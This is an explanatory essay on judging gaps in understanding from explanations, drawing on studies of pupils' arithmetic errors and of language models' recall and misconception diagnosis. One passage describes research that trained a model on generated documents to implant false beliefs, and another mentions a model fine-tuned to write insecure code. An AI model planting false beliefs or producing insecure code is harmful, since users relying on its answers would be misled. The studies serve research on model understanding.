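# Using a System's Own Explanations to Find Gaps in Its Understanding

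## What it means to find a gap in understanding from an explanation

Teachers who want to know what a pupil has misunderstood often ask the pupil to explain. A wrong answer shows that something went wrong, and the explanation may show what. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also produce explanations on request, so researchers can try the same method on them. This means inferring a real gap in understanding from a wrong explanation and the absence of a gap from a correct one, and either inference can fail while the other holds.

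Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MALRULELIB*, point out that a pupil who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is following a procedure, adding the numerators and adding the denominators, rather than guessing. Siegler and Lortie-Forgues (2017), in *Hard Lessons*, trace this procedure to a habit of reading a fraction as two separate whole numbers instead of one quantity. Jones, in *What are the common mistakes when adding fractions?*, describes trials that the research organisation NFER ran with pupils in Year 6, the last year of English primary school. On an easy question with equal denominators, 92% gave the right answer, 6/7, but a tenth of the lower achievers wrote 6/14. With unequal denominators, only 54% of pupils succeeded, and adding tops and bottoms was again a common error. Jones takes 6/14 as a sign that the pupil lacks a basic understanding of fractions. That inference rests on the answer alone,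 and the pupil's explanation could support or contradict it.

### Four sources of a wrong answer

Suppose the teacher does ask. One pupil says that nobody ever showed them how to add fractions, so they guessed. This pupil lacks the knowledge. Another says confidently that you add the tops and then the bottoms. This is a misconception, a stable wrong idea that produces predictable errors, so the teacher can expect 2/7 for 1/3 + 1/4. Chen and colleagues turn such ideas into malrules, which are wrong procedures that a computer can run on new problems. A third pupil looks at the page and says the answer should have been in sixths. This pupil understands the concept but made a slip.

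A pupil may correctly say that adding fractions requires a common denominator, yet see nothing wrong with an incorrect answer of 2/5. This pupil can state the rule but not use it. Educational researchers call knowledge that people use only in familiar settings "inert knowledge". Chen and colleagues give the example of a student who adds fractions correctly in bare notation but reverts to the wrong rule when the same sum is presented as slices of pizza.

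A gap in understanding is a concept that someone lacks, has wrong, or can state but not use. A slip is not a gap. A pupil who lacks the concept can still give the right answer through luck, recall or imitation (all called guesses here), so a right answer does not rule out a gap.

Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*. They split the knowledge that a task needs into components φ₀ to φ_N. For each component, the expert holds a version v_i^E and the student holds a version v_i^S. The student's gaps are the set of pairs (φ_i, v_i^S) for which v_i^S ≠ v_i^E. They also assume that people act rationally on whatever they believe, which means that every error comes from a faulty component. But real students and models also make slips and fail to use correct knowledge they have.

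### When the pupil is a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, a program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The picking usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Activations are the numbers the network computes afresh as it processes a particular input.

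Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the answer. Millière and Rathkopf explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that later computation can draw on these intermediate steps, and that a model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed when it can write the steps out.

All four sources of error have counterparts here, though missing knowledge is rarer than the wrong answers suggest. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without a chain of thought they could not recall 25–33% of them. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026)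 proposes a test for the same kind of failure that supplies only the first token of the right answer and has the model produce the rest. Both papers deal with facts. Unlike a concept, a fact such as the year of Lincoln's birth has no rule to apply to new cases, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to concepts.

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) describes something like a slip. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in all six tries and changed only the text around the question. Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the framing. The distinction matters in practice because an instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9% and 51% of these errors, but at most about 3% of the errors on questions that the model had never answered correctly.

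A teacher can tell a pupil's slip from a misconception by seeing whether the error comes back. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) do something similar with models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They collect at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the tendency towards one particular wrong answer, which a misconception should produce, and variance is the scatter among answers, which slips should produce. The share of variance in the total error runs from 0, where the model always errs in the same way, to 1, where every error is inconsistent.

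The consistency of a model's answers is only a rough guide to its understanding. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that answers also scatter when a question is ambiguous or when the model has no preference between the options, and neither is a fault in its understanding. Thirty identical wrong answers to one question may also come from a single wrong fact, whereas a misconception has to reappear in different problems.

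### What "explain" can mean

The teacher in the example could have asked for three different things. The first is a concept explanation, which is an account of the subject matter ("How do you add fractions?"). The second is a rationale, which gives the reasons for a particular answer ("Why did you write 2/5?"). The third is a self-report, in which the pupil describes their own knowledge or the cause of their mistake ("Which part of fractions don't you understand?").

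A concept explanation can reveal a missing or wrong concept, but it only requires the pupil to state what they know, so the teacher must also set a problem to find out whether the pupil can use it. A rationale gives more direct evidence of the error. It can show that the pupil applied a wrong rule, miscopied a digit in a sound method, or recited a correct rule and then did not use it. There is some evidence that written steps contain information that the answer lacks. When Chen and colleagues asked language models to predict a student's next wrong answer, including the student's working improved the predictions by 3 to 15 percentage points. But a program had generated that working by running the malrule, so the steps were bound to match the cause of the error. A real rationale is not guaranteed to be faithful, that is, to reflect what actually produced the answer.

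A model's rationale is easy to confuse with a self-report, since the same question can prompt either. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model asked why it gave an answer produces a justification in terms of the subject matter, not a trace of its activations, and that this justification is a further output computed from a text that already contains the answer. This is fine for many purposes, since people who ask "why?" usually want reasons, but it is a problem for diagnosis because a model can give a good justification for an answer it reached in some other way.

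A self-report could in principle reveal any kind of gap, including a plain absence, but it is also the most demanding method because the system must have usable information about itself. Graham and colleagues asked a model, trained to write insecure code using other researchers' recipe, whether it differed from a standard assistant. In one sample it mentioned generating malware, which was close. In another it said it was designed to write romance. These two were extremes, and most of the answers were vague, but a questioner who had drawn only one sample would not have known how accurate it was.

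### The two inferences, premise by premise

The step from a wrong explanation to a gap looks like this when written out:

1. The system explained the concept wrongly.
2. A system that had the concept, and could use it, would have explained it correctly when asked in this way.
3. So the system has a gap.

The argument depends mainly on line 2, which says in effect that a system can put into words whatever it understands. There are known exceptions. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the habit of treating every failure on a test as a lack of the ability being tested. In one of their examples, researchers asked models which was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and separately compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the models' answers did.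 *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) likewise concludes that a model may fail a question about language even though its probabilities contain the relevant information.

The mismatch persists, but it can shrink as models get larger. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures an "inarticulate gap", the grammatical knowledge that a model retains but cannot express in chat. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap for the languages with the most training text fell from 0.228 in the smallest model to 0.038 in the largest. For languages with little or no training text, it was small at every model size, mainly because the models had hardly any grammatical knowledge to express. So the premise is safer for a large model working in English than for a small one, at least for grammar.

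The step from a correct explanation to the absence of a gap needs a different premise:

1. The system explained the concept correctly.
2. A system with a gap in the concept would have explained it wrongly.
3. So the system has no gap.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) shows why judging people's understanding from their explanations so often works. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake, so the definition reveals the misunderstanding.

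Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant string as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. A person who answers the whole keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. The same holds for models if their set of possible interpretations, F_l, equals F_h, or at least if models have no misunderstandings that people can't have. That is a strong assumption about a system whose training text contains thousands of correct definitions to imitate. Mancoridis and colleagues use the word "potemkin" for a failure to use a concept whose keystone the system has answered correctly.

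The two premises do not support each other. For example, a system could put everything it understands into words and also recite definitions of things it does not understand. Its wrong explanations would be reliable signs of gaps, but its correct ones would be weak evidence that it understands.

### Explanation as a diagnostic test

As written, each of these premises is a claim that something always happens. Neither is likely to be true without exception, so it is more useful to ask how often each one holds. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* sets out two measures that apply here, sensitivity and specificity. If a wrong explanation counts as a positive test result, sensitivity is the share of real gaps that the test flags, and specificity is the share of sound concepts that it leaves unflagged. The premise behind "wrong, so there is a gap" therefore requires perfect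 specificity, and the premise behind "right, so there is no gap" requires perfect sensitivity.

Someone holding a single result wants to know something else. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that mark a real gap, and the negative predictive value is the share of clean results that are truly clean. Here is an invented example, in which a model explains 100 concepts and has gaps in 20 of them:

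| | Gap | No gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanation (flag) | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct explanation (clean) | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The test flags 12 of the 20 gaps, a sensitivity of 60%, and passes 72 of the 80 concepts without gaps, a specificity of 90%. Of the 20 concepts it flags, 12 have gaps (60%), and of the 80 it passes, 72 have none (90%). The percentages match only because the test happens to flag as many concepts as there are gaps.

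The 90% is only a modest improvement, since someone who declared every concept sound without asking for an explanation would be right 80% of the time. The flag is more informative because it raises the chance of a gap from 20% to 60%.

Predictive values also move with how common gaps are. If p is the share of concepts with gaps, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

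A stronger model might have gaps in only 5% of concepts. Out of 1,000 concepts, the same test would flag 30 of the 50 gaps and 95 of the 950 sound concepts, so a flag would now be right 24% of the time and a clean explanation almost 98% of the time. Sensitivity and specificity may also differ between language models, although medical texts usually treat them as stable properties of a test. The shrinking inarticulate gap suggests that specificity may rise with model size, but a stronger model may also be better at reciting explanations of concepts it cannot use, which would lower sensitivity.

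### What could count as the truth

We cannot calculate an explanation's sensitivity and specificity as a test for gaps until we have decided which concepts really have gaps. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, stresses that both measures describe a test relative to a reference standard. A doctor can sometimes check a screening result against a biopsy. There is no equivalent check for a gap in a model's understanding, and the explanation being tested cannot serve as its own reference standard.

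The most natural standard for judging whether a model understands something is whether it can handle many varied problems, but the result depends on how strict the standard is. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if a model gets it mostly right on at least one of two heavily primed tasks, and as known only if the model gets it mostly right on all four of a set of ordinary questions, so the same fact can meet one standard and fail the other. Another standard uses probes, small classifiers that read a property off the model's activations, but a probe also needs to be checked against something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that neither success nor failure on a single test proves whether a model has a capacity.

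Researchers can also create the gap themselves. Hiranaka and colleagues build simulated students by altering one to three parts of an expert's knowledge, so they know what is wrong with each student. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train it on falsehoods. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents per false claim, written as though the claim were true. They then tested whether the claim spread to related tasks, held up when challenged and looked like genuine knowledge in the model's activations. Plausible falsehoods often passed these tests, but blatant ones took hold less firmly. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

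If the critique is the explanation under test, a researcher who counts the planted belief as a real gap has to record a miss, while one who decides that the belief never properly took hold records the same transcript as correctly showing no gap. Whoever sets the standard therefore has to say beforehand which uses of a concept count, because the measured sensitivity will depend on that choice.

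## Misconceptions and how they are inferred from answers, written steps and interviews

Long before anyone asked language models to explain themselves, researchers who study children's arithmetic used prediction as their reference standard for identifying misconceptions. If a single wrong rule reproduces a pupil's past mistakes and also predicts the next ones, the pupil probably has that misconception. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described BUGGY, a computer program that works this way. Collins (1978) explains in *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning* that the program contains every procedure needed for addition and subtraction, and represents a pupil's error as a small change to one of them.

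### Errors as edits to a correct procedure

Brown and Burton called a changed procedure of this kind a bug. One common subtraction bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. For 81 − 38, the units give 8 − 1 = 7 and the tens give 8 − 3 = 5, so the pupil writes 57 instead of 43. Anyone who has worked out this rule can predict the pupil's next mistake. For 253 − 118, the columns give 8 − 3 = 5, 5 − 1 = 4 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the predicted answer is 145, while the correct answer is 135.

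In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) define a bug so that saying a pupil has one predicts both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They accept a bug only if it generates the pupil's answers to an entire test, which makes it unlikely that a few random errors will be mistaken for a bug.

A single problem is often not enough. Suppose a pupil writes 67 for 80 − 27. The smaller-from-larger bug gives that answer, but so does a narrower bug in which the pupil borrows correctly except under a 0, where they just copy down the bottom digit. Brown and VanLehn's catalogue of bugs contains several such pairs, and a second problem can separate them:

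| Procedure | 80 − 27 | 81 − 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53 | 43 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 67 | 57 |
| Copies the bottom digit if the top digit is 0 | 67 | 43 |
| Writes 0 in any column that needs borrowing | 60 | 50 |
| Writes 0 if the top digit is 0 and the bottom digit is not | 60 | 43 |

The pupils with the two narrower bugs get 81 − 38 right because it has no 0 on top. Their correct answer rules out the broader bugs, but it is no evidence that they understand subtraction. An explanation could distinguish the narrower bugs from the broader ones without the second problem. A pupil who says "zero take away seven is seven" is using a different rule from one who says "you take the little number from the big one", if their words match what they do.

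Errors caused by a bug can look like carelessness to a teacher. Collins gives the example of a pupil who forgets to reset the carry after using it, so that carries pile up from column to column. This pupil gets 41 + 9 and 216 + 13 right but writes 1345 instead of 1245 for 328 + 917. With the same bug, the pupil would write 1361 for 446 + 815 and 700 for 201 + 399. Collins suggests that a child who counts carries on their fingers and forgets to fold the fingers back down would make this mistake.

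Brown and Burton ran BUGGY on a subtraction test taken by 1,300 pupils in grades 4 to 6. According to Collins, about 40% used essentially correct procedures, about 40% made systematic errors, and the remaining 20% made errors in which the program detected no pattern. The most common bug was changing a 0 to a 9 when borrowing without then borrowing from the digit to its left, which gives 158 for 103 − 45. Only 107 pupils, or 8%, had this bug. Because there were so many different bugs, a teacher who assumed the most common one would usually be wrong.

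The unexplained 20% is hard to interpret because BUGGY can detect only the bugs its designers have listed and combinations of them. In *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, Brown and VanLehn call the catalogue ad hoc by design. Some pupils in the 20% may have made slips, and others may have followed rules that nobody had yet written down.

*Repair Theory* tries to explain where pupils' wrong rules, or bugs, come from. Brown and VanLehn propose that a pupil who is missing part of a procedure gets stuck and improvises. A pupil who has never learned to borrow and meets 1 − 8 might abandon the problem, swap the digits and write 7, or write 0 and move on. Researchers have observed all three. The theory also allows the pupil to add the digits, which nobody had seen, and Brown and VanLehn acknowledge faults in their account of how procedures become incomplete. Three pupils may follow different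 wrong rules because none of them knows how to borrow, so identifying a pupil's rule does not by itself identify what the pupil needs to learn.

### What interviews find behind a good score

BUGGY works from wrong answers, so it is of little use when a pupil scores well. Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, describes a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Benny's school used Individually Prescribed Instruction, in which children worked alone through graded materials and moved on when they scored 80% on a test. He was further ahead than most of his class. Erlwanger was visiting the school to help children who had fallen behind, and began talking to Benny only because he was willing.

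Benny converted fractions to decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and then placing a decimal point in the sum. He wrote 2/10 as 1.2 and 5/10 as 1.5. He also gave 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and saw nothing wrong with that. To place the point in a calculation, he counted the digits after the decimal points in the whole problem and put the same number in his answer. This works for multiplication, so he correctly gave 0.024 for 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4, but he used the same rule for addition and got 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4. A test on multiplying decimals would not have revealed that he was applying the rule to the wrong operations.

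Benny passed his tests partly by studying the marking. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. An aide checked his work against a key that allowed one answer per question, so 2/4 counted as wrong if the key had 1/2. Benny rightly objected that these are the same number, but he then concluded that his other rejected answers were also the key's answers in another form. He thought, for example, that 1.0 and 2 8/10 were equally good answers to 2 + 0.8. Being marked wrong could not correct him, because he had an explanation for it. His false belief was about what makes an answer right, which none of the test questions covered.

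Erlwanger asked Benny how he had decided on an answer, without teaching him or hinting at which answers were correct, and then gave him another case. The evidence for each wrong rule was therefore much the same as in BUGGY, namely that the rule kept producing the student's answers. The interview added a quick way to find the rules, including those that happened to give correct results.

Benny's misconceptions were also hard to correct. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks, first to explore Benny's ideas and then to give remedial lessons, and by the end Benny seemed to know what he was doing. Five weeks later, Benny correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as 0.08, but he was again adding 0.3 and 0.4 to get 0.07, while giving 0.7 for 3/10 + 4/10. When asked about the difference, he said that one sum had decimals and the other did not.

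Benny was the first of the six case studies that made up Erlwanger's dissertation (Leatham, 2014). His case shows that a pupil can score well despite serious misconceptions, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

### From interviews to multiple-choice tests

In *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026) write that interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which students talk through a problem as they solve it, give rich information but take too long to use with every student in a large class.

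A concept inventory keeps some of that information in a form that a computer can mark. Researchers collect students' wrong ideas by listening to them and reading their work, then write multiple-choice questions in which the wrong options are the answers those ideas would lead to. The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992 to test understanding of Newtonian mechanics. In one question, a small car pushes a large truck. Newton's third law requires the two forces to be equal, but a student who believes that the larger object always exerts the greater force will choose the option in which the truck pushes harder. Researchers have since given tests of this kind to language models too.

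If the options work as intended, students who choose one wrong answer should also choose others that follow from the same idea. Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, looked for such patterns in 4,509 sets of answers from before a physics course and 4,716 from after it. They found 9 groups of linked wrong answers before the course and 11 after it. Most matched misconceptions that the inventory's designers had in mind. The rest seem to arise because several questions refer to the same situation, so wrong answers can go together without sharing a misconception. An earlier analysis that Wells and colleagues discuss also found signs that some students kept choosing the same letter when they were unsure. A student whose wrong idea is not among the options has to pick one that represents a different idea.

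With a concept inventory, one still has to infer the student's reasons for an answer. Two-tier tests, which the science educator David Treagust developed in the 1980s, follow each question with a second one that asks for the reason. The choices usually include reasons that students have given in interviews. A two-tier question for Benny might have him work out 8 × 0.4 and then choose between two reasons for his answer, either that eight lots of four tenths make thirty-two tenths or that an answer always has as many decimal digits as the problem. Benny would correctly get 3.2 but choose the second reason, which would reveal a misconception that his answer alone would not.

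A wrong answer with the right reason suggests a slip, or a rule that the student can state but not use. Guessing is also less of a problem, because with four answers and four reasons, a student who guesses both has a 1 in 16 chance of full marks, compared with 1 in 4 for the answer alone. Knowledge tracing and related statistical methods deal with guesses and slips by estimating how often they happen. The main weakness is that the student only has to recognise a good reason. Someone who would never have thought of the thirty-two tenths may still see that it sounds better than the alternative.

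### Coherent theories or fragments

All of these methods assume that a student's wrong idea will still be there when the question changes. Researchers disagree about how far that is true. On one view, students hold something like a theory. The misconceptions behind the Force Concept Inventory include the belief that a moving object carries a "motive power" that keeps it going, which resembles physics before Galileo. Someone with this theory should apply it to balls, rockets and hockey pucks alike.

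Andrea diSessa, a physicist turned education researcher, proposed instead that intuitive knowledge comes in pieces, which diSessa calls phenomenological primitives or p-prims. These are small, general ideas drawn from everyday experience, such as the idea that more effort produces more result. They are not right or wrong in themselves. The truck question may bring to mind the idea that bigger things have bigger effects, while a question about two identical cars may not. The same student could therefore get Newton's third law wrong on the truck question and right on the car question without changing their mind about anything.

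If students have coherent theories, a teacher can use one good explanation to predict their answers to many other problems. On diSessa's view, an explanation mainly shows which ideas that particular question evoked, so a wrong explanation is weaker evidence of a lasting misconception, and a correct one is weaker evidence that the student will do well on other problems. The views also suggest different teaching, since a teacher who finds a false theory will try to replace it, while one who finds a sensible idea used in the wrong place will try to show where it applies.

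Inconsistent answers to questions about the same concept would support diSessa's theory. But Wells and colleagues point out that the Force Concept Inventory was not designed to measure this, and they say they cannot decide between the theories from their analysis. Benny's case partly supports both theories. His rules were consistent enough for Erlwanger to write them as formulas, but he added tenths correctly as fractions and incorrectly as decimals. For diagnosis, it is safer to assume fragmented knowledge, because a teacher who is wrong about that has only asked a few unnecessary questions, while wrongly assuming a coherent theory may lead to a diagnosis that fails on the next problem.

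### Predicting the next mistake from written steps

Chen and colleagues tested whether language models can identify a student's misconception from one problem and predict the mistake it will cause in another. Their library MalruleLib, released in January 2026, contains 101 malrules (consistent wrong procedures) drawn from 67 research sources and written as programs, along with 498 problem templates to run them on. They showed nine models one mistake by a simulated student and asked them to predict the student's answer to a new problem. For example, a student evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13 by adding 8 and 5. The next problem is to find the straight-line distance between the start and end of a walk 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, and the model has to predict that the student will answer 11 blocks.

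The models solved 66% of the problems correctly themselves. They predicted the student's wrong answer 56% of the time when the new problem had the same form as the first, but only about 40% of the time when the form changed. So they often recognised a pattern in one kind of problem without finding the misconception behind it. The nine models had between 4 and 120 billion parameters and did not include the strongest commercial systems.

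Some of the failures may be due to ambiguous answers, since one wrong answer can fit several rules, as 67 does for 80 − 27. Written steps should remove much of that ambiguity, and they helped most of the models. But the average for problems in a new form rose only from 40.5% to 46.5%, and one small model, Qwen3-4B, did worse with the steps. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from applying the rule to the new problem.

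Telling the models the misconception did not solve this. When it was described in words, such as "students distribute square root over addition", they predicted the resulting wrong answer only 32% of the time, although the set of problems was not exactly the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that training pushes models to correct mistakes instead of reproducing them, and that words like "distribute" or "cancel" don't specify exactly where to apply the wrong step. The second reason applies to human readers too, since a pupil may sincerely state a wrong rule and still leave the teacher unsure what the pupil will write next.

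### When the reader gets the explanation wrong

A student's explanation can be misinterpreted even if the explanation itself is not wrong. Benny said that 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2 because the numbers are "reversed", which sounds as if he understood that order does not matter in addition. But he also thought that he could reverse 2/1 to get 1/2, and an editor concluded in a note to Erlwanger's paper that Benny was probably noticing patterns of marks on the page.

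Computer programs have been analyzing students' explanations since the late 1990s, when Arthur Graesser and colleagues at the University of Memphis began work on AutoTutor. For each question, this tutoring program has a list of ideas that a good answer should contain and a list of known misconceptions. It compares what the student types with every item on both lists and counts an item as present if the match is close enough. Early versions measured the match with latent semantic analysis, which represents a text by adding up numerical representations of its words. This method ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "the truck pushes the car harder than the car pushes the truck" from the same sentence with "car" and "truck" swapped.

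Language models take account of word order, but matching an explanation to a list is still difficult. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, used 922 conversations from an online tutoring platform, in which human tutors had identified the student's misconception. There were 546 different labels, most of which appeared only once. Their system works in three stages:

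1. A language model reads the question, the student's answer and the conversation, and writes down a possible misconception.
2. A second program retrieves the labels that are closest to it in meaning.
3. A language model puts those labels in order of likelihood.

The best version used a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with extra training for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, did poorly when it was given the whole list of labels and told to choose.

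Some of the system's wrong diagnoses look correct. In one case, it inferred that a student had confused the gradient of a line with the horizontal change, but according to the tutor, the student had confused it with the point where the line crosses the y-axis. Both descriptions are about gradients and use many of the same words, but students with these two misconceptions would write different answers and need different help.

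Another example raises doubts about the tutors' labels as well. A student answered 14 to "7² = ?". The tutor concluded that the student confused squaring with doubling, while the system concluded that the student multiplied the base by the exponent. Both rules give 14. For 7³, the system's rule gives 21, while the tutor's rule doesn't apply because it concerns only squaring. The student's other messages don't show which diagnosis is right, because the student only asked for help, said "ok", and answered 49 when the tutor asked for 7 × 7. Scoring the system against the tutor's label therefore treats one of two plausible diagnoses as the correct one.

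Noticing a mistake and identifying the misconception behind it are different skills. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested both in five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Mistral-7B was the best at detecting mistakes in a set of conversations containing both right and wrong answers, but the worst at naming the misconception, with at most 25.5% correct. Qwen3.5-9B was the most accurate at naming but only average at detection. It chose the right misconception from 55 possibilities 54.5% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

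Showing the models more of the conversation made them more likely to call any answer wrong, including correct ones. Their sensitivity, the share of wrong answers they caught, rose from 57% to 79%, while their specificity, the share of correct answers they accepted, fell from 44% to 20%. On two other sets of conversations, which contained only wrong answers, the same tendency looked like an improvement.

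Lee and colleagues then tested whether a correct diagnosis helped these models teach. Another language model simulated the students, and a tutoring session counted as a success if the student solved a new problem afterwards. Tutors given the true misconception succeeded in 76.6% of sessions, and tutors given a false one in 80.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Either the tutors ignored the diagnosis or the simulated students overcame the misconception regardless of what they were told. The success rate depended far more on how the students' final answers were scored. In a related experiment, exact matching against the expected answer gave a success rate of 42%, while a language model judging the same conversations for understanding gave 81%. Human raters checked 200 conversations and mostly agreed with the language model.

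Stronger models are much better at naming misconceptions. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave 13 models short programs, each with a beginner's wrong prediction of what the program would do. One program checks whether a list is empty and looks at its first item only if it is not. The beginner predicts an error, wrongly believing that the computer always does both, even when the list is empty. Given a list of 30 misconceptions, models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, picked the right one 92% to 98% of the time. They described it correctly in their own words 85% to 92% of the time. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer picked the right one from the list 53% to 75% of the time.

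Misconceptions were easier to diagnose from these questions than they are in real pupils. Each question had a wrong answer designed to reveal a specific misconception, and the models saw only those answers, so they never had to consider whether the beginner had made a slip. Parker and Zavala-Cerna used real mistakes from 3,802 enrolments in online medical courses. They gave language models the quiz questions, the students' most common wrong answers and the lecture transcripts, and had the models infer the misconceptions. Subject experts rated the results as excellent. These ratings show that the misconceptions are plausible to experts, but confirming that the students had them would require asking the students or predicting their answers to new questions.

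## What people's own explanations reveal and miss

Asking students about their mistakes helps only if they can answer accurately. Psychologists have been testing how well people can do this since the 1970s, and much of the evidence comes from research on self-explanation. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) uses the term for explaining new material to oneself to make sense of it. The explanation is addressed to oneself but is about the material. A student who says that the forces must cancel because the block isn't moving is explaining physics, while one who says "I don't get this line" is giving a self-report. Studies of self-explanation usually collect both.

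### Noticing what one doesn't understand

Research on self-explanation began with a study of eight university students. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues had them read a textbook chapter on Newton's laws, pass a test on it, and then work through three solved problems, saying after each line what they understood. The students then solved 19 new problems. The researchers divided them by score into four "good" students, who averaged 82%, and four "poor" students, who averaged 46%.

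One of the solved problems concerns a block hanging from three strings that meet in a knot. The textbook tells the reader to treat the knot as "the body" but doesn't explain why. The reason is that all three forces act there, so they must cancel out. Three of the four good students said they didn't understand the instruction, while none of the poor students mentioned any difficulty.

Across the three examples, the good students said an average of 9.3 times per example that they didn't understand something, compared with 1.1 times for the poor students. The poor students said an average of 6.2 times per example that they did understand. The difficulties they reported were always with equations, and their questions were often vague, such as "Well, what should you do here?" The good students asked more specific questions, such as whether there would be acceleration due to gravity.

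A teacher who relied on these students to say what they didn't understand would have heard about eight times as much from the good students, who needed less help, as from the poor ones. Both groups talked about equally while solving problems, so the poor students weren't simply quieter people. But there were only eight students, and the study can't show whether noticing their difficulties made the good students successful or whether knowing more physics made the difficulties easier to notice.

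Chi and Bassok (1988), in *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations*, lean towards the second possibility. They suggest that a student with a partial mental framework can tell which piece is missing, while a student with hardly any framework has nothing for a new line to conflict with and may feel everything is fine. This would also explain why the good students' questions were more specific. If they are right, people's reports of their own gaps are least reliable where the gaps are largest.

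The study also compared the students' comments on the examples with their earlier statements of Newton's three laws, which they gave in their own words before seeing the examples. Chi and colleagues divided the laws into 12 parts, and the good and poor students both stated an average of 5.5 of them. In their comments on the examples, the good students again used 5.5 parts, three of them new, but the poor students used only 1.25. A teacher could therefore have used the comments, but not the initial statements, to predict who would struggle with the problems. Chi and colleagues think that the two groups started out equal and diverged as they studied the examples. If so, the initial statements did not conceal an existing difference.

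### Explaining changes what a student knows

If explaining helps students learn, their explanations can show more than they knew beforehand. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) tested whether explaining helps by giving 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence text about the heart and circulation. Fourteen pupils had to explain each sentence after reading it, and the other ten read the whole text twice. Scores on questions rose by 32 percentage points among the pupils who explained and by 22 points among those who only read.

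The researchers also worked out how each pupil thought blood moves around the body. Many began with a single loop, in which blood goes from the heart to the body and back. There are actually two loops, because blood returns to the heart from the lungs before it goes to the rest of the body. By the end, 8 of the 14 pupils who explained had a detailed, correct picture, compared with 2 of the 9 other pupils who had started without one.

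Some of this advantage may have come from other differences between the groups. The pupils who explained spent about two hours on the text, and the others spent about one. The experimenter also asked the first group what 22 parts of the system were for, which helped prepare them for the harder test questions. But other researchers have found similar benefits. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports a meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018), which combined 69 comparisons from 64 research reports. On average, students prompted to self-explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than students who were not.

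The benefit depended on what the prompt asked for:

| Type of prompt | Average benefit (standard deviations) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualize | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify | 0.42 | 20 |
| Metacognitive (about one's own thinking) | 0.19 | 3 |

The Psychologist quotes the meta-analysis as saying that self-explanation helps learners monitor their understanding and fill in missing information. So it is a little surprising that prompts about students' own thinking helped least, although three studies are too few to settle the matter. The figures also measure how much students learned, but a prompt could show a teacher a gap without helping the student close it.

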